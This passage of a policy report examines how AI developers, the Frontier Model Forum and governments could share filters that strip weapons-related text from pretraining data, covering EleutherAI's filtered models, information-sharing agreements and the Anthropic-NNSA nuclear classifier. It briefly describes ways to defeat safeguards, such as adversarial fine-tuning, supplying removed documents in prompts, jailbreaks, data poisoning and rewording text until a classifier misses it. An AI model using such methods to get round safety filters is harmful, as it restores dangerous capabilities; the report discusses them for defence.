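EleutherAI has done the most to let others copy its work. It published the 18 models and a link to the project's code. One model is an unfiltered baseline, and the other 17 were trained on filtered data or received other safety treatments. EleutherAI also released training snapshots, up to 101 for a single model, so that researchers can study how filtering affects learning over time.

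The team withheld the documents that its filter had removed. The models' page doesn't list the full blocklist, the classifier's weights or the labelled training data as released. A competent developer could still rebuild much of the filter by following the published method, registering for access to the WMDP papers and using a free language model to write extra examples.

The result would still filter only proxy biology in English, with no coverage of chemical or nuclear weapons. The models aren't a substitute for a product either, since they haven't been trained to follow instructions and EleutherAI advises against deploying them. The release is most useful for studying filtering, and a small company would still have a lot of engineering to do before it could use the filter on its own data.

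Small developers could avoid that work if others shared filtered text instead of a filter. EleutherAI trained its models on DCLM, a public collection of web pages, and other small developers can do the same. Somebody could filter such a collection once and publish the result, and developers that used it would need no classifier, labels or secure storage. But anyone could compare the filtered collection with the original and recover the documents that the filter had removed. The publisher could hide the hazardous documents among many harmless ones by removing both, but this would waste good text.

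### How far the dependence goes

EleutherAI needed other people's labels and donated chips, but the companies that release the most capable open models have much more money. Reflection, for example, could afford to build its own quality classifiers. It first tested two free ones on a small set of documents that its staff had picked by hand. They scored 0.65 and 0.52, where the score is the chance that a classifier ranks a good document above a bad one, and guessing would give 0.5. Reflection then had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained a small classifier on the labels. The new classifier scored 0.91.

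A company that can do this can also build most of a hazard filter, but it may lack the expertise to say which documents are hazardous. Language models can recognise a well-written page, but they have been much less consistent at judging whether a biology paper reveals a dangerous method. The result is also a reason for caution about borrowed classifiers. Part of the gap probably reflects different ideas of what makes a page good, and developers could also disagree about what makes one hazardous.

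The developers that need the most help don't make the riskiest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. A pool that served only non-profits and small companies would save them money but do little about the open models most able to help someone build a weapon. To reduce that risk, the pool would have to offer something rich developers also want, such as labels from weapons experts they can't easily hire.

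Many small developers never pretrain a model. Casper and colleagues describe how open-weight models often pass through several groups, each of which modifies and redistributes them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model inherits the effects of the original developer's filtering, or lack of it. A few companies' decisions about pretraining data can therefore affect many products. But a company that modifies the model later can put hazardous knowledge back, deliberately or by training on unfiltered scientific papers.

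Some developers may not want a filter even if it is free. Reflection found that a standard set of web filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematics, code and science pages it wanted for Beam's training data, about 1.8 trillion tokens. To keep those pages, it sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for each subject. Science, technology and mathematics made up almost a quarter of the text Beam learned from. Reflection made these choices for quality, and they don't show that it opposes hazard filtering. But a developer that values technical text this much would probably want good evidence before using a filter that removes some of it.

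Moonshot was willing to remove data only up to a point. According to Maier, it justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Under a standard like this, a developer could remove less as closed models improve. Such a developer might not want a more accurate filter, because it isn't trying to remove as much of the dangerous skill as it can.

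Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, criticized open-weight developers in autumn 2026 for only then beginning to invest in filtering, which he considers the simplest approach and a limited one. By then his team's method had been public for more than a year. Cost may explain why non-profits hadn't copied it, but it is a poor explanation for companies that run thousands of chips for weeks. Those companies probably had other priorities.

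O'Brien also now thinks his own paper was too optimistic about filtering and should have put more weight on the ways an attacker can get around a filter, by fine-tuning the model or supplying the missing documents in a prompt. He no longer believes, as he did in 2025, that someone who can find the documents gains little from the model. He can already program, but he gets much more done by having AI agents run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who already has the right documents might benefit in the same way.

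He worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution, and wants open-weight developers to put much more money into making models resistant to tampering. That research is difficult, and he doesn't think developers can solve the problem by scaling up known methods alone. A free shared filter could add to the problem if developers adopted it and did nothing more. But a pool that also shared labelled data could help with the research he wants, since methods such as suppression need examples of hazardous text to train a model against.

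## What do the companies' sharing agreements cover?

Six of the largest AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement for exchanging sensitive safety information in March 2025, as members of the Frontier Model Forum. It is the closest thing the industry has to a legal basis for a shared filter. The published summaries of the agreement don't mention pretraining filters. Some of the wording could cover them, but most of the examples concern attacks on models. Small open-weight developers can't take part in the agreement.

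### What the members agreed to share

Companies were exchanging some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum before they had a formal agreement. The Forum made sure that researchers at the other firms heard about several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) published by Anthropic, and about OpenAI's published reports on threats it had found. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the companies could share and what legal protections they needed. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can still withhold relevant information it discovers.

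The agreement covers three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. "Threats" are attempts to manipulate a model or access it without authorisation, and members can share what they know about who is responsible. "Capabilities of concern" are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons or cyber attacks.

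The agreement also limits what a company may do with information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. The table gives them in shortened form, and its last column is an interpretation, because the Forum doesn't discuss pretraining filters in this list.

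| Permitted use | What it includes | Possible relevance to a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe development of models | Safety-specific development practices, including writing synthetic data for fine-tuning | Filtering is a practice of this kind, though the example concerns a later stage of training |
| Safeguards | Defences against known attacks, such as data poisoning | Filtering helps defend open-weight models against adversarial fine-tuning |
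| Safety research | Research that promotes responsible development and independent testing | Experiments on filtering |
| Model evaluations | Safety benchmarks and simulated attacks | Tests of what a filtered model still knows |
| Safety guidance development | Internal policies and compliance procedures | Written definitions of what to remove |
| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems | Checking the company's own filter for gaps |
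| Threat detection, incident response, and monitoring (three separate uses) | Spotting attackers and misuse, and preparing for incidents | Little or none |

### Would a filter fit the terms?

The contract isn't public, and it may contain definitions that settle this question. Going by the summaries, the agreement would cover sharing a filter only if what one company sends is one of the three kinds of information and the other company puts it to a permitted use.

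The second test looks easier to pass, because removing weapons-related text before pretraining is a safety-specific development practice in the ordinary sense. The Forum's example is about fine-tuning, but the word "including" suggests that other practices count too. A company that had properly received labelled hazard data could therefore probably use it to build a filter.

It is less clear whether another company could send the data. The agreements would easily cover some information about filters. For example, OpenAI's finding that halving several biology datasets barely changed a model's biology skills is information about a CBRN capability. A member could probably also warn the others that its filter had missed a certain type of paper, since that gap would make any model trained on the filtered data less safe.

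It's harder to tell whether the agreement covers a classifier or a collection of labelled papers, since neither is a flaw in a model or a threat to one. The best argument for including them is that they show which knowledge gives a model a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on the scheme, from February 2026, says that members may share "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks and similar attacks, so the agreement isn't limited to written reports. But for capabilities of concern it mentions only information. A company's lawyer might want clearer wording before the company sends a rival the weights of a classifier.

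Data poisoning is the only example in the three categories that deals directly with training data. Defences against it look for text that an attacker planted, whereas a hazard filter mostly removes genuine research that scientists published for good reasons.

The limits on use would help a pool, because without them a company could use thousands of shared, expert-labelled virology papers to improve its own biology products. The agreement appears to forbid this, but the Forum hasn't said how it would detect a breach or what the consequences would be.

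### How the members treat biological data

Guidelines that the Forum published ten days before announcing the agreement give a better idea of how cautious its members are about hazardous data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests of AI models into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the main findings and harmless example tasks.
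- **Trusted networks:** detailed methods, full descriptions of how an attack might work and detailed analysis of the results. These networks can include government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets. Only organisations that need these to make decisions or protect against the risk should have them.

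The private tier includes training data that a developer used to make a model better at a biology test. The Forum advises against sharing this data even semi-publicly, because of the potential for misuse, the developer's commercial interests and the danger of drawing attention to it. The guidelines aren't about filters, but much of this reasoning would apply to labelled hazard data, which an attacker could use to undo a filter.

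Two footnotes allow for more sharing. One says that developers may want to announce publicly that they excluded certain training data, such as virology. This small step would give outsiders more information than many companies do now. The other suggests that evaluators could share private test datasets through trusted networks, such as the Forum. A set of labelled documents for measuring a filter's recall isn't very different from a private test dataset, so members might agree to share it sooner than a much larger collection for training classifiers.

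The guidelines also suggest that developers could share a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. That works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it works badly for a gap in the filter used on an open-weight model's training data, because the developer can't recall the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's members don't all use filtering to the same extent. Its 2025 report *Frontier Mitigations* described classifiers and keyword filters for pretraining data, but added that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment. A month later, in a list of safeguards against biological misuse, the Forum noted that at least one member's safety framework mentioned data filtering, but not all did. A member that doesn't filter would have little use for a shared classifier and might not want to pay experts to label data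 for one.

### What they have shared so far

By February 2026, the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop resources for dual-use prompts, which could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. These resources cover biology and cyber security, and include datasets for testing models and documents on how models should respond.

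These datasets are the closest known equivalent to shared hazard data. They suggest that the members' lawyers were willing to let competitors work together on sensitive biological test material. But a prompt is usually a short question, while a pretraining filter has to classify whole papers and web pages. A dataset of prompts could help companies agree on which subjects are dangerous, but it wouldn't contain enough real documents to train a good filter.

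The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it hoped to publish more about these resources later in the year. As of 10 September 2026, its *Publications* page listed new briefs on testing models in several languages and on AI agents that use biological tools, but nothing whose title referred to dual-use prompts.

Members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one without permission. The Forum's executive director has described this as a safety problem too, because the new model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. But companies also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their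 models. Sharing a pretraining filter would benefit them less commercially, since the main beneficiaries would be smaller developers and the public.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the scheme works. In the May 2026 brief, the Forum said shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. It hasn't published how many items the companies exchanged, which companies contributed most, or how often a member used what it received. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The number of contributions from each member would be much less sensitive, and would show whether all six take part or a few make most of the contributions.

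### Plans to include others

The Forum plans to extend the scheme. In February it said it would try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers. It also wanted to use the scheme to develop and share tools that would benefit the wider field but were too hazardous to publish. In May it said it was working to "develop, host and distribute" a broader range of safety tools.

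A pretraining filter would fit these plans much better than it fits the existing agreement. A classifier that is useful to many developers but dangerous to publish is the sort of tool the Forum describes, and its plan to host tools could extend to hosted scoring. But the Forum hasn't named any tools it intends to host, or said whether a group like EleutherAI could use them. Starting with other frontier developers could bring in large open-weight companies but would leave out small ones. Whether the Forum would be a good custodian also depends on its security and independence.

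The scheme showed little sign of further progress over the summer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the same three categories at the end of June, and the publications page had no newer update on the scheme in September. The Forum's executive director, testifying to a US House subcommittee on 4 June, described the agreement as one among the six members. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

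The request about export controls matters for a filter because labelled hazard data could include technical details that a US company can't legally send to a foreign developer. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, so a pool might not be able to share its most useful data with some of the developers whose models most need filtering.

### Why sharing is separate from incident reporting

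The Frontier Model Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continually, usually by choice, so that everyone can learn from it and prevent future harm. They report incidents to an authority after something specific has gone wrong, often because the law requires it. In slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST that month, the Forum said it has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

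The Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from formal reporting, because companies will share less if telling a sharing group about a problem automatically creates a duty to report it to a regulator. It thinks voluntary sharing is usually better for near misses and early warning signs, while formal reporting should cover events that meet a clear definition.

This argument applies especially to a shared filter. Suppose ten developers use the same classifier, and one discovers that it misses papers on a dangerous technique when they are written in a certain style. The other nine need to know quickly, because their models have probably learned from the same papers. But if the company that found the gap expects to be investigated as soon as it mentions the problem, its lawyers may advise it to fix its own filter and say nothing.

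The argument has limits. The Forum's member companies would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow reporting rules. The brief also gives no example of an AI company that shared less because it feared a penalty. And once an open-weight model is public, a government may need to know about a serious gap in its filter even if nobody has misused it yet.

One solution would be to base the duty to report on the event itself. A company would then have to report a serious gap whether or not it had told the pool, and telling the pool about a minor one would create no new duty. The company would therefore gain nothing legally by not telling the pool. This seems consistent with the Forum's advice, though the brief doesn't go into that much detail.

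### The planned Standards Authority

In September 2026, news reports described plans for a second industry body, which could set rules, whereas the Forum mainly exchanges information. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the proposal with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.

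Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would therefore differ from FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

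The companies had first tried to set up a body with the US government. That effort stalled, according to 李's Chinese-language summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI rules, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

According to the summary, the new body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for independent auditors. None of the published accounts mentions training data or pretraining filters.

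In September, the companies still hadn't decided whether the body would test models itself or leave that to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already does some of this work. They also hadn't decided who could join or which models would count as frontier models. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that there was no public information about how the body would enforce its standards.

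As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports that the new body has launched. Meanwhile, the US government has acted on one of the body's planned subjects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The companies may therefore need auditors before the new body has decided who is qualified.

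Even without a specific plan for training data, the body could turn a company's general promise to limit dangerous capabilities into a requirement to filter, perhaps with a minimum recall on a shared test. Its auditors could also check whether a company filters its data and how well the filter works, without making the details public.

Some people in the industry worry that the body would shut out competitors, especially open-weight developers, who might have no say in the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a broader complaint in September, accusing the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

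According to 李, the companies didn't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out might spare small developers some costs at first, but the first standards would then come from companies that mostly keep their model weights private and so need pretraining filters less than open-weight developers do.

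If the standards required filtering, the cost would burden small developers most, because they have no filters of their own to reuse. The requirement would be much fairer if the companies that wrote it also had to offer smaller developers a classifier, or at least hosted scoring, at an affordable price.

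## What have governments contributed, and what more could they do?

Some of the knowledge needed to build a good hazard filter exists only inside governments. Defence and intelligence agencies know which published methods work, which ones old weapons programmes tried and abandoned, and what would-be attackers are looking for. They also employ scientists with security clearances and can legally keep material that could get a company into trouble. So far, governments have contributed very little of this expertise and capacity to filtering. The US government has helped one company build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and the UK government has supplied researchers for filtering experiments on published biology.

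The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI developers need threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards. For a filter, this information would be most useful in labelling documents. A university virologist can judge that a paper is dangerous in principle, but someone who has read the files of an old weapons programme may know that the paper's method fails for a reason it doesn't mention, or that a dull paper on an industrial process solves the hardest step in making a weapon.

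The law also limits what companies can do alone, most clearly for nuclear weapons. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), explains that US law classifies information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it comes into existence. A company that hired physicists to mark up documents on weapon design could therefore end up holding classified information that nobody had given it. Biology has no such rule, and the US has no government-wide system for judging which biological data are dangerous to train on. Much hazardous biological information is already public, so a filter probably has more to remove there than in nuclear physics, but the government has less practice at identifying what should be removed.

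### What a government's label gives away

Suppose ten public papers each describe a different way to carry out the same step, and a defence laboratory labels two of them hazardous. Anyone who sees the labels learns which two methods the government thinks would work, and an attacker also learns which eight to skip.

The laboratory could hide its judgement by labelling all ten papers hazardous. A reader would then learn only that the step matters, but the filter would also remove eight harmless papers. Little would be lost if the subject were obscure, but for a method that thousands of ordinary laboratories use, this approach could remove much of the biology that developers want to keep.

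Giving developers a trained classifier instead of the labels only partly solves the problem, because anyone who has it can run the ten papers through it and compare the scores. A government could reveal much less by keeping a secret test set. A developer would submit its classifier, and the government would run it on the test set and report a single number, such as recall. The developer could use that number to judge whether to trust the filter, but not to work out how to fix it. No government has publicly offered this service for pretraining filters.

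### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is the closest known precedent for a government and an AI company building a hazard filter together, but it screens conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, rather than the data Claude learns from. Anthropic's experiment with filtering pretraining data, which Chen and colleagues published the same week, was a separate project.

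The partnership began with testing. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been checking since April 2024 whether people could use Claude to get dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic started building a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA drew on its testers' findings to write a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.

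The NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other their best evidence for checking the classifier, because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes, and the two sides repeated the cycle. Anthropic found this process harder than the technical work.

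In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of about 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. That is too few to show that false positives are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless text would still flag none of the 80 about one time in five. A pretraining filter with the same false positive rate would remove about eight million harmless documents from the 410 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

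Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations, where it wrongly flagged some about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but gave no error rates for real conversations.

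Much of this procedure could work for a pretraining filter. An agency could write indicators for documents instead of conversations, then check the filter's scores on artificial examples. But pretraining text ranges from forum posts to textbooks, so it is harder to imitate than a short chat prompt. Chen and colleagues had trouble with artificial test documents for this reason. A pretraining filter would also need its own second check, or it would delete a lot of news and history that merely mentions nuclear weapons.

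Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It called the partnership a blueprint, which suggests that each company would still have to work with the agency directly. Five months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) described continued uncertainty about which safeguards companies should build, partly because nuclear information is sensitive. The Forum has a group working on shared threat models, tests and safeguards for nuclear risks. But as of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of another company adopting the classifier or building its own version with the NNSA.

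This is a discouraging precedent for a pool. The project had a narrow subject, an agency with clear responsibility for it and a company eager to share the result, but it still isn't clear that anyone else has benefited. A pretraining filter for biology would lack the first two advantages.

### What the UK and US institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute has published more work on pretraining filters than any other government body. It contributed to *Deep Ignorance* and later ran the less encouraging study of protein models. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), Stephen Casper, a co-author from the institute, called filtering "a powerful tool" for balancing safety and innovation in open-source AI.

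In both studies, the institute contributed research skills. Both filters targeted public material, so the results don't show how much a government's secret knowledge would improve a filter. The institute could test this without revealing any of that knowledge by asking experts with security clearances to check a public filter's decisions, then reporting how often they disagreed with the filter.

The US institute, CAISI, mainly tests models. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating models and reducing risks, which could include work on filters. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that CAISI can assess models for national security risks only when companies agree, and that it can't issue binding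 rules.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how such testing works. The company gave the institutes' testers direct access to its safety classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attack came to getting through and adjust the next one. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases. The same approach would suit a pretraining filter. Government testers could reword hazardous documents until the filter missed them, then tell the developer which changes had worked.

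The UK is also setting up a new body with much more money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (October 2026) announced £100 million of government funding for the lab, an independent non-profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed up to £200 million more in computing, model credits, access to models and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

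The announcement doesn't mention pretraining filters or labelled hazard data. The lab could still work on these later, since its mission includes preventing biological threats. It will work alongside the UK's defence science laboratory and health security agency, which probably employ some of the people best able to label hazardous text. Funding needn't be an obstacle, since a dataset that cost ten times as much as WMDP would use only about 2% of the government's contribution.

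### What the European code asks for

The EU deals with filtering more directly, but asks for little. In July 2025, the European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter lists filtering and cleaning training data as a possible safeguard, but signatories can choose others. The code doesn't define which weapons-related text to remove or set a minimum recall for filters.

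The code says that companies may need agreements to share information about serious risks, provided they protect sensitive information and follow EU law. It also lets small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways. Neither provision requires a large developer to share its filter with a small one. The safety chapter also applies only to models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The EU presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2 × 10^22, several hundred times less, so a developer working at that scale would normally fall outside the chapter.

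The EU's proposed Biotech Act could add some biological expertise. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the draft would create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models and alert EU institutions if one seemed to pose a serious risk. The group could also tell developers what their filters had missed, though its main job would be to monitor the models.

### Proposals for a larger role

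American proposals go further, and most involve a "fusion" body, where intelligence agencies and other experts combine what they know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) makes the most detailed case for one. Rebecca Hersman formerly ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. She wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and frontier companies could exchange classified information, starting with biology. The center would have its own secure computers and staff with security clearances.

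Companies would tell the center about suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and what their models can do, but wouldn't hand over identifiable user logs or trade secrets. In return, they would get threat information to help them design classifiers. The center would also assess the hazards of releasing dual-use data. Hersman doesn't discuss pretraining filters, but experts who can decide whether a dataset is safe to release could also decide whether a document is safe to train on.

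Hersman relies on "tear lines" to get information out of the center. These divide a classified report into a full version and a less sensitive one that more people may read. The NNSA's list of indicators worked in much the same way. Hersman expects few company employees to get clearances, since the process is slow and limited to US citizens, and she thinks spreading sensitive information widely within companies would be unrealistic. A small open-weight developer probably has no cleared staff, so it would depend entirely on the less sensitive version.

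Hersman hoped the government would include the center in its plans under a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with the industry. That period ended in early October, and there appear to be no public reports that the center exists.

Other proposals would build on existing institutions. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for information on AI risks, working with CAISI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would put a smaller fusion cell inside CAISI. For a filter, CAISI has the advantage of already working with developers, while an intelligence office has better access to secrets but less experience sharing them with companies.

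The table compares the proposals. None of them mentions a shared pretraining filter, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Proposal | Where it would sit | Main task | Possible use for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center | A new permanent body with classified systems | Exchange threat information with frontier companies | Definitions and labels at a lower classification |
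| IAPS's federal fusion point | The intelligence director's office, with CAISI | Combine intelligence with reports from industry | Advice on what attackers are looking for |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' fusion cell | CAISI | Bring together AI and security experts from several departments | A team to write labels and check filters |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' data office | A new central federal office | Set standards for biological data, store it and manage access | Common risk categories and secure storage |

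The data office would be the most useful of these for filtering, because it would have to decide which biological data are dangerous. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want health, standards and security agencies to agree on common risk tiers, with stricter access for higher tiers and faster approval for trusted researchers. They base this proposal on a genetic database run by the US National Institutes of Health, where a committee approves access to sensitive data and users can work with the most sensitive data only in the cloud. Developers could use the same tiers in their filters instead of inventing their own.

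Restricting dangerous data at the source would also leave less for filters to catch, since a dataset that never reaches the open web won't end up in a web-based training corpus. Axios reported that one such plan would protect only a narrow band of data and leave most biology open. Restriction works best for data that scientists haven't yet released. It can't do much about papers already on thousands of websites, and most of the Belfer proposals concern genetic sequences, protein structures and experimental results more than ordinary text. A text filter would still need people to read and label documents.

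Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to make frontier developers disclose which categories of biological data they train on. They cite a review of about 370 biological AI models in which fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards, including filtering. Disclosure by category would let outsiders see which developers had left out a subject such as virology, but not how well their filters worked.

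The government could reward filtering without requiring it. The Belfer report recommends making federal contracts, grants and cloud credits conditional on basic safety standards for AI and biology. It also recommends offering tax credits and access to government testing facilities to companies that exceed those standards. Cloud credits would help small developers most, because the credits could pay for the test training runs that show whether a filter works.

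### Could developers rely on a government?

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand both weapons and machine learning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. For this reason, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want faster hiring and more flexible pay, and Hersman suggests borrowing company staff on temporary assignments. Borrowed staff could help build a filter, but labelling has to continue for as long as developers use it, because someone has to read new papers as they appear.

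Political priorities can change quickly. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) describes how the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and refocused it on securing commercial systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration was reviving biosecurity work years after making deep cuts to the departments involved. A pool that depended on one agency's experts could lose them after an election or a budget cut. Developers with their own copies of the classifier could keep using it, but it would gradually go out of date.

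Relations between governments and developers can go badly wrong, as they have between the US government and Anthropic, its partner on the nuclear classifier. In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company responded by disabling both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it planned to stop using the company's models for classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic challenged the designation in court and lost by two votes to one. It was seeking a new hearing in October, according to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals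 court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

These disputes, though not about filters, give companies another reason not to tell the government about gaps in their filters. Hersman, who described public-private trust as "running low", proposes barring the use of shared information for regulatory punishment or law enforcement. A written rule would help, but a company in such a dispute might doubt that the government would follow it.

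Foreign developers would have even less reason to rely on Washington, because the export controls showed that the US can cut off access to AI systems at short notice. It could also cut off access to a hosted filter. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to review foreign access to high-risk biological datasets and consider export controls on some of them. That is a reasonable way to protect dangerous data, but it would make it even harder to include Chinese developers in a pool.

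Hersman thinks a fully joint center would take too long to negotiate, even among close allies. She prefers a network of national bodies, beginning with the US and the UK and perhaps extending to Australia, Canada and New Zealand. She also expects the knowledge gap between the US and UK and most other countries to widen. Developers outside the network might get only general definitions and test results.

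Going further has some international support. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) argues that managing AI's risks is often in the common interest of competing countries and companies. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government research academy, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, the EU's AI Office and the UK, Japanese and Korean institutes. Their participation doesn't commit these organisations to sharing a filter, but it suggests that a pool limited to published biology might be possible across borders, even if one built on military secrets isn't.

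A government that helps decide what a model shouldn't learn might be tempted to filter out material that is embarrassing rather than dangerous, such as accounts of its own past weapons programmes or accidents at its laboratories. If the labels were secret, outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest security judgement from a political one. Overcaution is probably a more common danger, since an official could face serious consequences for clearing a hazardous paper but is unlikely to be blamed for removing a useful one.

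Developers can limit this problem by running the filter themselves and reading a sample of what it removes. They could also publish how much text it removes in each broad subject. Publishing these amounts would reveal whether the filter had started deleting political history, but would not tell attackers which biology papers to look for. If a government supplied only the filtered dataset, developers could not check what had been removed unless they could compare it with the original.

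## Is one pooled filter better than several separate ones?

A good shared filter would probably work better than what many developers would build alone, mainly because some of them would otherwise filter badly or not at all. But a single filter would spread its mistakes to every model that relied on it. The evidence supports pooling expert labels more strongly than it supports having everyone use the same classifier. Most of that evidence comes from hiring, lending, medicine and ordinary web text, and no published study appears to compare pooled and separate hazard filters.

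### The case for pooling

The argument rests on four claims:

- Expert labels are expensive, and developers who work alone pay for the same ones again and again.
- More varied labels make a better classifier.
- A filter trained on one organisation's data works on another's.
- People seeking dangerous help will use whichever capable model has the weakest filter, so one developer's good filter achieves little while others have bad ones.

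The cost of labels is well documented, but duplicated labelling is harder to show because companies don't publish what their experts have labelled. Cost alone can also lead developers to share without planning to. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), a paper on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, notes that organisations end up relying on the same systems partly because few can afford to build their own. Something similar may be happening with WMDP, which many researchers already use to test safeguards.

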